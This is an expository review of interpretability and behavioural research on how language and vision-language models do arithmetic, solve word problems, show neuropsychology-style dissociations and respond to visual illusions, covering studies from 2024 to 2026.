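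Estimating a model's depth from the number of sequential calculations it can complete can be misleading, as GPT-6 Astra shows. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, asked models to do long sequences of small calculations without reasoning tokens. At a 50% success rate, Astra could complete about seven times as many steps as GPT-4 and four times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. If each calculation took a fixed number of layers, Astra should be about seven times as deep as GPT-4. But Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that its depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

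Baert later noticed that Astra could predict some results statistically, without doing every step. All the models scored lower on versions of the test that made this harder, but Astra still scored about three times as high as the others.

Astra's design may be part of the explanation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a method called recurrent depth, in which a network runs the same layers more than once for each token. Subramani suggests that this gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. Baert points out that in some such designs, the early layers can also read what later repetitions produced for previous tokens. The longest possible chain of operations would then grow with prompt length, even if the number of repetitions per token were limited. Neither the test scores nor the details OpenAI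 has published are enough to settle this.

### What mistakes in addition reveal

Arithmetic also requires several steps, and its errors can be more informative than those on factual questions because they depend on the digits in predictable ways. People learn to add from right to left and carry as they go, but many language models write the answer from left to right, one digit at a time. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a model must already account for the carry from the tens column.

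Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one digit ahead when adding. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry and the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. A model that does not look ahead to the units has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

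From this rule, Baeumel and colleagues predicted that models would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, depending on whether the prompt included an example. However, the prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so the rule actually predicts 95.0%. Three of the four measured scores are at least two percentage points higher than that, which suggests that the models often guess correctly or sometimes look further ahead.

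A controlled comparison provides better evidence. The researchers wrote five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. Both models did well when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds, and struggled when these digits added up to 9. They struggled both when the units produced a carry, as in 246 + 155, and when there was no carry at all, as in 256 + 142, so carrying in general can't be the difficulty.

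Linear probes support this explanation. When Mistral and Gemma were about to write the first digit, probes at every layer read the last digit of the answer with less than 24% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. The middle digit was easier to read. In this case, the errors correctly indicated which information was missing inside the network.

### How models represent and add numbers

The errors did not reveal how the models combine the digits they do use. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models on sums of numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a kind of helix.

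In the sum 37 + 25, for example, 37 is at 7/10 of a turn on the circle with a period of 10, and 25 is at 5/10. Adding the angles gives 12/10, which is the same position as 2/10, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with a period of 100, the sum is at 62/100 of a turn. No step corresponds to carrying a one. This is the Clock algorithm, which some small networks use for modular addition, applied here with several circles and a line.

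In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 move the two numbers to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14–18 combine them, and those in layers 19–27 turn the result into logits. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran activation patching with values calculated from their formula instead of real activations. For addition, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 increase from real activations. The formula worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

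Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used linear probes and the logit lens to map the order of events in LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 layers:

1. By about layer 14, probes can tell what kind of sum the model is dealing with.
2. By about layer 19, they can read the result and whether there are carries.
3. After about layer 28, they can reliably read each digit of the result.
4. The correct answer reaches first place in the logit lens between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

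The second and third phases may be less distinct than they seem. Yan's probes for the result had to distinguish ten neighbouring numbers, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. The probes for the digits had to work across a much wider range of sums, so the digits might have appeared later partly because their test was harder.

The probes' success with carries doesn't show that LLaMA carries as people do, because a carry can be worked out from the numbers and their sum. If the model carried from right to left over successive layers, the carry from the units should appear first. Instead, the probes for all three positions began to improve around layer 14 and were nearly perfect by layer 19.

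The behavioural and internal studies agree that these models do not simply follow the school method. Their accounts of what happens instead conflict less than they seem to, because looking one digit ahead describes which information a model uses, while the helix describes how it represents numbers. A model with a memorised table of digit pairs could make the same mistakes as one that adds angles. The models also differ. LLaMA-3 can write a three-digit answer as a single token, so it has to prepare all the digits at once, and probes could read all three. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right, which leaves few errors to analyse.

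### A model's account of its own addition

Asking a model how it adds is much easier than inferring its method from behaviour, but the answer can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

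The model probably learned this description from the many explanations of addition in its training data, and separately learned to add. Its explanation is also a behavioural measurement, but it measures what the model writes about addition, not how it adds. The same caution applies to reasoning that a model writes after its answer is settled.

### A stage map for word problems

The most detailed recent map of processing stages concerns word problems, in which a model must work out what to calculate before calculating it. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses three for breakfast and four for baking, and sells the rest for $2 each. Qu and Gomes propose that the model first discards the story, then plans the operations, (x − y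 − z) × u, then inserts the numbers, and finally calculates (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18.

| Stage | Layers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the story | up to 22 | accuracy of probes for names and objects falls from 78% to 53%, about chance |
| Planning the operations | 22–36 | activation patching |
| Inserting the numbers | 36–40 | accuracy of probes for the numbers rises from chance to 77% |
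| Calculating | 40–80 | accuracy of probes for the answer rises from chance to 93% |

Qu and Gomes placed the boundaries at layers where the activations for different problems suddenly became less similar, and used the other methods to interpret them. No probe could detect the plan, because the same plan can take many equivalent forms. They therefore compared pairs of problems that differed by one operation. They gave the model a written solution that was complete for the shorter problem but lacked a step for the longer one. They then copied activations at the last token of the solution from the shorter problem into the longer one. This had little effect at layer 30, but at layer 36 it made the model nearly as ready to give its final answer as it was on the shorter problem.

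This is good evidence that information about the required operations reaches that position between layers 30 and 36. But in this experiment the model's context included written reasoning, whereas the probes came from problems it answered directly, so the map combines results from two situations. The last stage is also very broad, covering half of the network and ending at the final layer. Most of what Yan divides into phases would fall within it.

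The map can locate a fault that accuracy alone cannot, since a wrong total could come from a bad plan, a misplaced number or a slip in the calculation. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a word problem often makes models fail, and Qu and Gomes traced this failure to the planning stage. Strengthening the attention heads that opposed the wrong plan corrected 51% of the failures.

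## Inferring stages from selective failures

Qu and Gomes traced wrong answers to the planning stage by looking inside the model. Neuropsychologists, who study the mental effects of brain damage, have traditionally worked from behaviour. They compare the tasks a patient can no longer do with those the patient still does well, and infer which mental processes are separate. Researchers have begun to give some of the same tests to vision-language models.

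### Single and double dissociations

A dissociation is a pattern in which one ability changes while another stays intact or changes much less. A patient who does far better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation. Two patients with opposite single dissociations form a double dissociation. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives the example of PW and CAV, two patients with acquired reading problems. The table shows how many words each read correctly, followed by two invented patients:

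| Patient | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| PW | 13% | 67% |
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| Invented, mild damage | 80% | 90% |
| Invented, severe damage | 40% | 20% |

PW's scores alone are weak evidence of separate processes, because abstract words may just be harder. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the analogy of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but can't run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it. Similarly, if abstract words need 80% of some mental resource and concrete words need 40%, damage that leaves 60% spares only the concrete words.

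This explanation fails for CAV, who read abstract words better than concrete ones. The traditional conclusion is that the two kinds of word depend at least partly on different processes, and that PW and CAV have damage to different ones.

The invented patients also each do best on a different kind of word, but the one with mild damage outperforms the other on both kinds. A single resource could produce this pattern if, as damage increases, scores for concrete words stay high at first and then drop sharply, while scores for abstract words decline steadily. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. It can be excluded only if each patient outperforms the other on one task, as PW and CAV do.

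The reasoning resembles Sternberg's criterion of separate modifiability, with brain damage in place of experimental factors. It doesn't reveal the order of the processes. Bullinaria notes that researchers have explained the same double dissociation in reading both by modules that work in parallel and by modules that work in series. (A module is, roughly, a part of the system devoted to one function.)

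### Fifty-one tests of vision

In April 2025, a team led by Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs reported results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 51 visual tests. Twenty-nine of the tests came from collections that researchers and clinicians use to examine patients, and 22 came from a set based on classic psychology experiments. The models had to name a picture, choose the best match for it, say whether two pictures were the same in some respect, or answer a yes-or-no question. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026).

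Published human scores existed for 24 tests. For the other 27, the team recruited 60 people online. Clinicians consider a score significantly impaired if it is more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. One test had no published standard deviation. On the other 50, GPT-4o and Claude each had 18 deficits by this standard, and Gemini had 16. If scores follow a normal distribution, a healthy person would score this low on only about one test in 50.

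The threshold can exaggerate a deficit when nearly all people do well. One of the clinical collections has only five trials per test, so a single mistake lowers the score to 80%. If healthy people average 98% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold is 88%, and one mistake counts as an impairment. The total number of deficits is therefore more informative than the result of any one of these short tests.

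The team also sorted the tests into three levels. Low-level tests cover simple properties, such as the length or orientation of a line. Mid-level tests require grouping parts into a shape or separating a shape from its surroundings. High-level tests require knowledge of objects, for instance to name a silhouette.

On average, the models did slightly better than people on the high-level tests. On a scale where 0 means equal to human accuracy, they scored 0.39 lower on the low-level tests (p = 0.003) and 0.32 lower on the mid-level tests (p < 0.001) than on the high-level tests. Their low- and mid-level scores did not differ reliably (p = 0.55).

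### Levels of human vision and stages of a network

The three levels come from theories of human vision, in which early brain areas extract edges and simple features and later areas combine them with knowledge. The team assigned each test to a level using the test designers' intentions, its own judgement and the informal opinions of 11 other vision scientists, and it warns against treating the labels as precise. The assignment used no information about the networks, so a poor score on low-level tests does not show that the fault lies in a model's early layers.

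The results are hard to reconcile with a strict human-style hierarchy. If a model had to judge the lengths of lines correctly before it could recognise the outline of a banana, then a model that judged length poorly should also recognise outlines poorly. The models recognised outlines well, so recognition evidently doesn't depend on judging length accurately. It may still use information about lines that the model can't compare or put into words, but only internal evidence can show whether the image encoder holds that information.

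Storrs suggests that the training data may be responsible, since captions often name objects but seldom describe the exact size and position of lines. Unlike PW, who could presumably read abstract words before the brain injury, a model may never have learned to compare lines. Its failure can therefore reflect a lack of training rather than a fault in a particular stage.

The gap between levels may also partly reflect a difference between naming things and comparing them, because the naming tasks were mostly in the high-level group. One comparison avoids this problem by keeping the format and the objects the same. The models named separate letters and shapes about as well as people did, but their accuracy fell considerably when the same letters and shapes overlapped, so the overlap must have caused the drop.

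Even this is a single dissociation, because none of the three models was good at the simple tests but bad at recognising objects. Their profiles were similar, with correlations above 0.79 between their scores. According to Storrs, selective visual deficits in people usually affect complex things such as faces, which is roughly the opposite problem. But pairing a person who has such a deficit with GPT-4o would not make a valid double dissociation, because the inference assumes that both patients had the same mental organisation before their injuries, and a person and a language model did not.

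### What newer models can do

The three models date from 2024, and later models have closed some of these gaps but not others. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 barely exceeded chance on two variants of its tasks, which included comparing two images and following a continuous line. In *BabyVision* (2026), people solved 95.0% of the mazes, and the best result among the leading models was 30.0%, by Gemini 3 Pro. On mirrored patterns, people scored 88.9% and the best of these models scored 50.0%.

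By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached human performance in two-dimensional spatial reasoning, scoring 96.0 in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026). In November, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it in *HumanSightBench* on 2,876 visual questions that three people had independently answered correctly. Astra solved 65.6% when allowed three attempts per question. It solved 83.4% of the fine-grained discrimination questions but only 27.5% of the counting questions. Su and colleagues had removed questions that models already answered reliably, so these figures underestimate how well models do on simple visual tasks in general. The removal may also have affected some categories more than others, which makes the contrast between them less certain.

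The same two evaluations show that a category's name is a poor guide to the processing it requires. Astra scored 93.1, close to human performance, on "visual grounding" in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, but 31.7% on "grounding" in *HumanSightBench*. Judging by the scores, counting questions make up about four-fifths of the *HumanSightBench* category.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) comes closer to the mid-level tests by examining whether models complete interrupted outlines and group similar items as people do. On shape, the best closed models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, but other closed models of the same tier did not. The paper attributes human-like grouping to the training recipe and finds that neither accuracy nor size guarantees it. This makes it less likely that the deficits found in 2024 came from a stage that such models necessarily lack.

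### Comparisons with aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language abilities after brain damage, often from a stroke. Two studies from 2026 compared the errors of people with aphasia to those of LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers damaged one layer at a time by adding random noise to its weights:

w′ = w(1 + ε),

where w is a weight and ε is a random number with an average of zero. They varied the strength of the noise and the share of the layer that received it.

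In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested whether people name pictures in two stages. In the standard theory, they first select a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. Saying "dog" for a cat is a semantic error and suggests trouble in the first stage, while saying "mat" is a formal error and suggests trouble in the second. LLaVA, the model the researchers damaged to compare with patients, selects among words but has no stage that assembles sounds. They therefore predicted that the damaged model and the patients would make semantic errors on the same pictures, but would not match on formal errors or neologisms (invented words that sound little like the right one).

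Yang and colleagues compared 88 patients with the model on 175 pictures, using about 37 million naming attempts by the model. For each kind of response, they calculated whether the pictures that often produced it in patients also did so in the model. The rank correlations were between 0.32 and 0.50 for six kinds, including correct answers, semantic errors and failures to respond. The correlations for formal errors (0.11) and neologisms (0.08) were not significant. They conclude from this pattern, and from a known gap in the model, that selecting words and assembling sounds are separable stages in people.

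The evidence for a clean boundary is weaker than the two sets of correlations suggest. The 95% confidence interval was 0.17 to 0.46 for semantic errors and −0.04 to 0.26 for formal errors, so they overlap. When the noise was in layer 19, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27, though picking the best of 40 layers inflates that figure. Nonwords that resemble the target, such as "sheeb" for "sheep", also correlated (0.35), although the theory assigns them to the sound stage. Yang and colleagues suggest that weak knowledge of a word's meaning makes such errors more likely. A simpler possibility is that some pictures are difficult for both people and models, which would produce a correlation without any shared stage. As with the levels of vision, the errors were assigned to stages using a theory, not the data.

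Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared the model with patients' brain scans. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They fitted regressions that predict the damage in each of 24 brain regions from the proportions of a patient's errors. The naming data came from 214 patients and the sentence-completion data from 184.
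2. They gave the same tests to damaged versions of LLaVA and entered its error proportions into the regressions, which returned a predicted brain injury.
3. They compared this prediction with the average injury of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, and with the injuries of five patients chosen at random.

The prediction was closer to the matched patients in 67% of the naming and 68% of the sentence-completion conditions. The regressions also linked semantic errors more strongly to a lower route through the brain (the ventral stream), and sound errors to an upper route (the dorsal stream). Neuroscientists have found a similar separation in people.

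However, Fridriksson and colleagues caution that this separation may come from the patients whose data trained the regressions. The concern is serious because the regressions' only input from the model is its error proportions. Given a made-up list with many semantic errors, the regressions would also tend to predict ventral damage. The result therefore shows that the damaged model produces some human-like mixtures of errors, but it is no evidence that LLaVA has two corresponding stages.

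### Double dissociations without modules

The main objection to inferring modules from double dissociations comes from simulations with small neural networks. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a network that reads words through their meaning and has no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Damage in one place mainly impaired abstract words and damage in another mainly impaired concrete words, as in the patients PW and CAV.

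The explanation is that the network represented concrete words with more semantic features, such as "hard" or "found in kitchens", than abstract words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words therefore made better use of the recurrent connections, which pull an imprecise meaning towards a learned one. Abstract words depended more on the direct connections from spelling to meaning, though all words used both sets of connections.

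Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network with only a spelling layer and a meaning layer. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed 10–80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage it impaired concrete words more in some copies. A double dissociation can thus arise from damage to a single set of connections. Their criterion was lenient, though, because it counted any copy with larger errors on one kind of word. Damage to the connections within the meaning layer disproportionately impaired only concrete words.

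Researchers who look for the most striking cases can easily find such patterns by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes the apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose random damage affects two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the two scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among 1,000 damaged networks, about 23 will score more than 20 points higher on the first task, and about 23 will do so on the second. Reporting one network from each group would suggest that there are two modules, even though the networks have only one mechanism.

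Bullinaria thinks that some of these simulations are misleading because the networks are too small. In a small network, a single connection may contribute so much to an output that removing it changes the answer, so it acts like a small module. In larger networks, the double dissociations disappeared, and damage consistently affected irregular words before regular ones. But network size isn't the whole explanation, because he also found that frequent irregular items and rare regular ones can form a double dissociation in a large network without modules. He regards the dispute about Plaut's network as largely one of terminology, since one could call the two places where it was damaged modules.

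A dissociation can still rule out particular mechanisms. The patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. When damaged, Bullinaria's single-route models of reading could not reproduce this pattern, although they could reproduce the loss of irregular words. Chater also notes that this single dissociation challenges some network models, but rejects double dissociation as a general method for uncovering cognitive structure.

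### Modules that no single unit reveals

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, reply that researchers may have looked for modules in the wrong place. Two functions can use all the same units and still be separable. Suppose that a network stores two quantities, a and b, in two units:

unit 1 = a + b

unit 2 = a − b.

If a is 3 and b is 1, the units have the values 4 and 2. Switching off unit 1 leaves 0 and 2, from which later layers would read a = 1 and b = −1, so both quantities are wrong. But subtracting the average of the two units from each leaves 1 and −1, which removes a completely and keeps b at 1. The quantity a occupies a direction in the space of activations, although no unit is devoted to it. A set of such directions is a subspace, and removing it is called subspace ablation.

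Saha and colleagues define two functions as modular if ablating one subspace impairs only the first function and ablating another impairs only the second. In the strictest of their three versions of this definition, each subspace consists of whole units. The next allows any rotation of the activations, as in the example, and the loosest allows directions that are not at right angles.

They tested the definition on recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. The tasks included responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. An index measured how selectively each ablation impaired its own task, with 0 meaning no double dissociation. In networks with the tanh activation function, which earlier research had concluded lack modules, the index was 0.00 for whole units, 0.37 with rotation and 0.47 with the loosest version. Networks with the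 softplus activation function already scored 0.59 for whole units.

This is good evidence that a network can have separable functions without specialised units. The evidence is weaker for large vision and language models. For these, Saha and colleagues checked whether the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence in each subspace shared the right property, such as content or artistic style, but did not test whether ablation impairs a task. The method also requires researchers to name the two functions in advance, and it doesn't establish which operates first.

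It also does not justify the traditional inference. Saha and colleagues include a double dissociation in their definition of a module, but it must result from damage to subspaces chosen for the two functions. A stroke or random damage to connections does not meet this condition, so Plaut's warning about interpreting such damage still applies.

### Dissociations with black-box access

Subspace ablation changes a network's activations, and the aphasia studies changed its weights. An experimenter with black-box access can change only the stimuli and the instructions.

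Comparing different models is a poor substitute for damaging a single model. In *HumanSightBench*, Qwen-3.8-Max beat GPT-6 Astra at reading text (62.7% against 58.0%), while Astra beat Qwen at structured visual perception, which includes charts (82.5% against 73.1%). Each model did better on one task, so the scores pass the check for a resource artefact. But the models differ in their training and possibly their design, and Su and colleagues resized the images for Qwen but not for Astra. Any of these differences could have produced the pattern.

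In the aphasia research, Yang and colleagues measured how evenly the model spread its probability over all possible tokens, on a scale where 1 means all are equally likely. The average was 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for semantic errors and 0.83 for neologisms. This measurement requires no activations, but it does require the probabilities of all 32,000 or so tokens, and most interfaces return far fewer.

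Testing one model on varied stimuli avoids the problems of comparing models. An experimenter could ask a model to name either the letters in an image or their colour, and then either overlap the letters or make the colours paler. If overlap impaired only the naming of letters and paleness only the naming of colours, the two tasks would depend on processes that can change separately. The experimenter must also check that each altered image still contains enough information for the task, since otherwise a failure would not be evidence about the model. One way to check is to test people on the same images. In the 51-test study, people did much better than the models on images with overlapping shapes.

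## Visual illusions as tests of where an answer comes from

In a visual illusion, people misjudge a picture that contains all the information they need. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equally long lines end in small fins. The line whose fins open outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over it, even to someone who has just measured both. This is a dissociation between what people know and what they see. Vision-language models often give the same wrong answer as people, and there are three main explanations:

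- The image encoder distorts the figure, so the language model receives a description of two unequal lines.
- The model recognises a famous figure and recalls what people say about it.
- The encoder passes on the lengths accurately, but the language model turns them into the answer a person would give, because it learned from text by people who describe what they see.

Experimenters can test these explanations by changing the fins or by using an illusion that the model doesn't know:

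| Explanation | Fins reversed | Fins removed | Unfamiliar illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting encoder | names the other line | "same" | illusion answer |
| Recall | names the same line as before | illusion answer may persist | no illusion answer |
| Human-like report | names the other line | "same" | illusion answer |

The first and third rows are identical, so these tests can't separate a distorting encoder from a human-like report. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about errors in general, that the final answer looks the same whether the visual evidence is missing or present but unused. The second row assumes that the model recalls a fixed answer. If it instead recalls a rule, such as "the line with outward fins looks longer", it will name the other line when the fins are reversed, and only the unfamiliar illusion will distinguish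 recall from the other two explanations.

### Illusions where there are none

Early evidence favoured recall. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) altered ten famous figures so that the illusion disappeared, for example by drawing Müller-Lyer lines of obviously different lengths. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro still described most of these pictures as illusions.

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked separately how a figure looks and how it really is. One figure was the Ebbinghaus illusion, where a circle surrounded by small circles looks larger than an equal one surrounded by large circles. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of 28 illusions. For each of these 21 there was also a fake version that really is as it looks. In the fake Ebbinghaus figure, for example, the circle that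 looks larger is larger. For 17 of these fakes, GPT-4o answered the question about appearance correctly but the question about reality incorrectly. Claude 3.5 did the same for 16 of 17 fakes. The most common human answers were correct for every fake. The models' good results on the real illusions are therefore weak evidence of how they process the images.

### The instruction ladder

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on new drawings of 25 classical illusions. Each illusion had a normal version, a version with reversed inducers (the elements that cause the illusion, such as the fins) and a control version without inducers. With four drawings of each version, this made 300 images. Watanabe asked about every image at eight levels, or rungs, of instruction:

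| Rung | Prompt, using the Müller-Lyer figure as an example |
|---|---|
| −1 | falsely states that one line is longer, then asks which looks longer |
| 0 | asks which line looks longer |
| 1 | warns the model not to let appearances fool it |
| 2 | asks which line is actually longer |
| 3 | mentions that the figure is an illusion |
| 4 | mentions that it is an illusion of length |
| 5 | gives the illusion's name |
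| 6 | states that the lines are equal, then asks which looks longer |

Every rung except rung 2 asks about appearance. Two models, each with reasoning on and off, answered three wordings of each prompt 16 times, giving 460,800 answers.

For 13 of the illusions, the possible answers were the two sides and "same". A model that simply likes to answer "top" would seem to see the illusion whenever the top line is the one that looks longer. To prevent this, Watanabe used a direction measure,

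D = n(illusion side) / (n(illusion side) + n(other side)),

which combines the normal and reversed images and ignores "same". Suppose a model answers "top" to 100 normal and 100 reversed images. The first 100 answers name the illusion side and the other 100 do not, so D is 100/200, or 0.5. A weaker preference also cancels out: if 70% of the answers are "top" in both versions, 70 normal and 30 reversed images count towards the illusion, and D is again 0.5. A model that always follows the fins has a D of 1.

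The cancellation works only if the model names a side about equally often in both versions. If it answered "top" to 90 normal and 30 reversed images and "same" to the rest, D would be 0.75, even though it never named the bottom line.

The other 12 illusions had yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lines look parallel. Reversing the inducers does not change the expected answer to these questions, so Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images. The difference, Δ, is zero if the inducers have no effect.

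### The same image and a different question

| | Haiku, no reasoning | Haiku, reasoning | Sonnet, no reasoning | Sonnet, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers after the prompt states the truth | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Average D after the prompt states the truth | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Illusions with a reliable effect of the inducers after the truth | 6 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

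Haiku without reasoning shows why D is necessary. It gave the illusion answer 71% of the time, but its D was close to 0.5, so when it named a side, the inducers hardly influenced which one. Sonnet's answers did follow the inducers. With reasoning on, its D was 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer figure but only 0.50 for some others. The average Δ for the yes-or-no questions was smaller (0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.57).

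Sonnet's answers changed almost completely when the question changed from how a figure looks to how it actually is. If the encoder receives only the image, a change caused by wording alone must arise in the language model, as with the questions about contrast.

However, the encoder may still have been inaccurate, because a model could receive a distorted figure, recognise it and recall that the lines in such figures are equal. Watanabe did check that the models could see small differences, using control images without the inducers. When one line, disc or patch differed by 10%, Sonnet chose the correct side in at least 99% of cases, and Haiku did so in 77% without reasoning and 100% with it. But this doesn't show that the models could see the same difference with the inducers present.

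The false statements at rung −1 are further evidence that the picture matters. They always favoured the side opposite the illusion, yet D was between 0.81 and 0.87. On control images, where no illusion competed with the statement, Sonnet named the stated side in 84% of the answers that named a side. The illusion images outweighed a statement that Sonnet otherwise tended to follow. The evidence is weaker for Haiku without reasoning, which usually named the side opposite the statement even on control images (69%), possibly because the phrase "even so" in the prompt suggested a contrast.

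### Five figures that needed no illusion

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer even to the controls. The Fraser spiral consists of circles that look like a spiral because of a twisted pattern, and the models still reported a spiral after Watanabe removed the twist. They also reported movement in the controls for the Pinna–Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, two still drawings that seem to move. In every setting, at least 94% of the answers to the controls for these three figures were illusion answers.

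The fourth figure was the Kanizsa triangle, in which notches in three discs look like the corners of an undrawn triangle. When the notches faced outwards, the models still reported a triangle 90–100% of the time, and Sonnet reported one more often than it did for the real illusion. The models were probably recalling the illusion, though three discs arranged in a triangle could prompt a "yes" without any memory of it. Watanabe did not test people on the images, so there is no direct evidence of how they would answer.

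The fifth figure, the rotating snakes, is a pattern of discs that seem to turn. The order of their light and dark segments determines the direction. Both models reported rotation in the controls, where the order should cancel the effect. On the illusion images, Haiku chose one direction regardless of the order. Sonnet with reasoning almost always chose the direction people see (D = 0.99 at rung 0), so its answers depended on the picture as well as the figure's overall shape.

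But a model could also reach a high D by recalling a rule. Sonnet's D for the snakes was only 0.61 without reasoning, and reasoning may have raised it by helping Sonnet look up the segment order and apply what it had read about the direction. Similarly, a model could notice which line has outward fins and recall that such lines look longer. Watanabe accepts that the models may simply have learned how people describe these figures, and that the data cannot rule this out.

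### When the recalled answer is the truth

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested how vision-language models answer when the inducers stay in place but the physical facts change. Their image collection, VI-Probe, covers 27 illusions. For each original image, they made altered versions that reverse the correct answer, for instance by making one of two equal circles larger. As controls, they made versions of both the original and altered images without inducers. They also varied the wording by asking whether the targets were the same, asking whether they were different, or adding instructions. A model got credit for an image only if it answered both the "same" and the "different" question correctly.

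| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

R is the change in accuracy caused by the alteration when inducers are present, divided by the change when they are absent. For GPT-5, R is (91.7 − 4.5)/(96.6 − 52.2), or about 1.97.

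GPT-5's results are good evidence of recall. If its encoder made equal targets look unequal, the model should have failed on the original figures, but it answered 92% of them correctly. It failed on the altered figures, where the usual answer is wrong. Difficulty seeing the alterations explains only part of this failure, since accuracy on the same alterations was 52% without inducers.

Sun and colleagues interpret an R well above 1 as memory overriding vision, an R near 1 as competition between the two, and a lower R as weak vision. The last two interpretations are less secure. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a low R partly because it was right on only 22% of the originals, so its accuracy could not fall much further. For Claude Opus 4.1, the inducers reduced accuracy by 21.0 percentage points on the originals and by 21.6 on the altered images, so an R of 1 here means that inducers and alteration have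 additive effects. Whether effects on accuracy are additive depends on the scale, and these two interact on a logarithmic scale.

The ladder and VI-Probe can both be right, even though recall produces the illusion in one study and the physical truth in the other. Anyone who has read about the Müller-Lyer figure knows both that the lines look different and that they are equal. Watanabe's questions are about appearance, so recall supplies the first fact, whereas the questions in VI-Probe require the second.

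### An instruction to ignore prior knowledge

Sun and colleagues also instructed the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only from the image. On illusions of size, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered figures from 2% to 66% but reduced it on the originals from 98% to 14%. They conclude that GPT-5 can detect the differences but switches entirely between recalling an answer and analysing the image.

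The evidence that GPT-5 sees the figures better is weak. With the instruction, it failed on 86% of the figures with equal targets and succeeded on 66% of those with unequal ones. It could have got these results by answering "different" to most figures with inducers, whatever the true sizes. It still got 100% of the original controls right, so it did not have a general preference for "different".

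The inducers therefore had a strong effect once the instruction discouraged recall. A distorting encoder could explain this, but GPT-5 may also have taken the instruction to rely on "direct visual perception" as a request to describe how the figure looks. Sonnet gave illusion answers to such requests. One could separate these possibilities by asking which target is larger and checking whether the answers follow the inducers or the true sizes.

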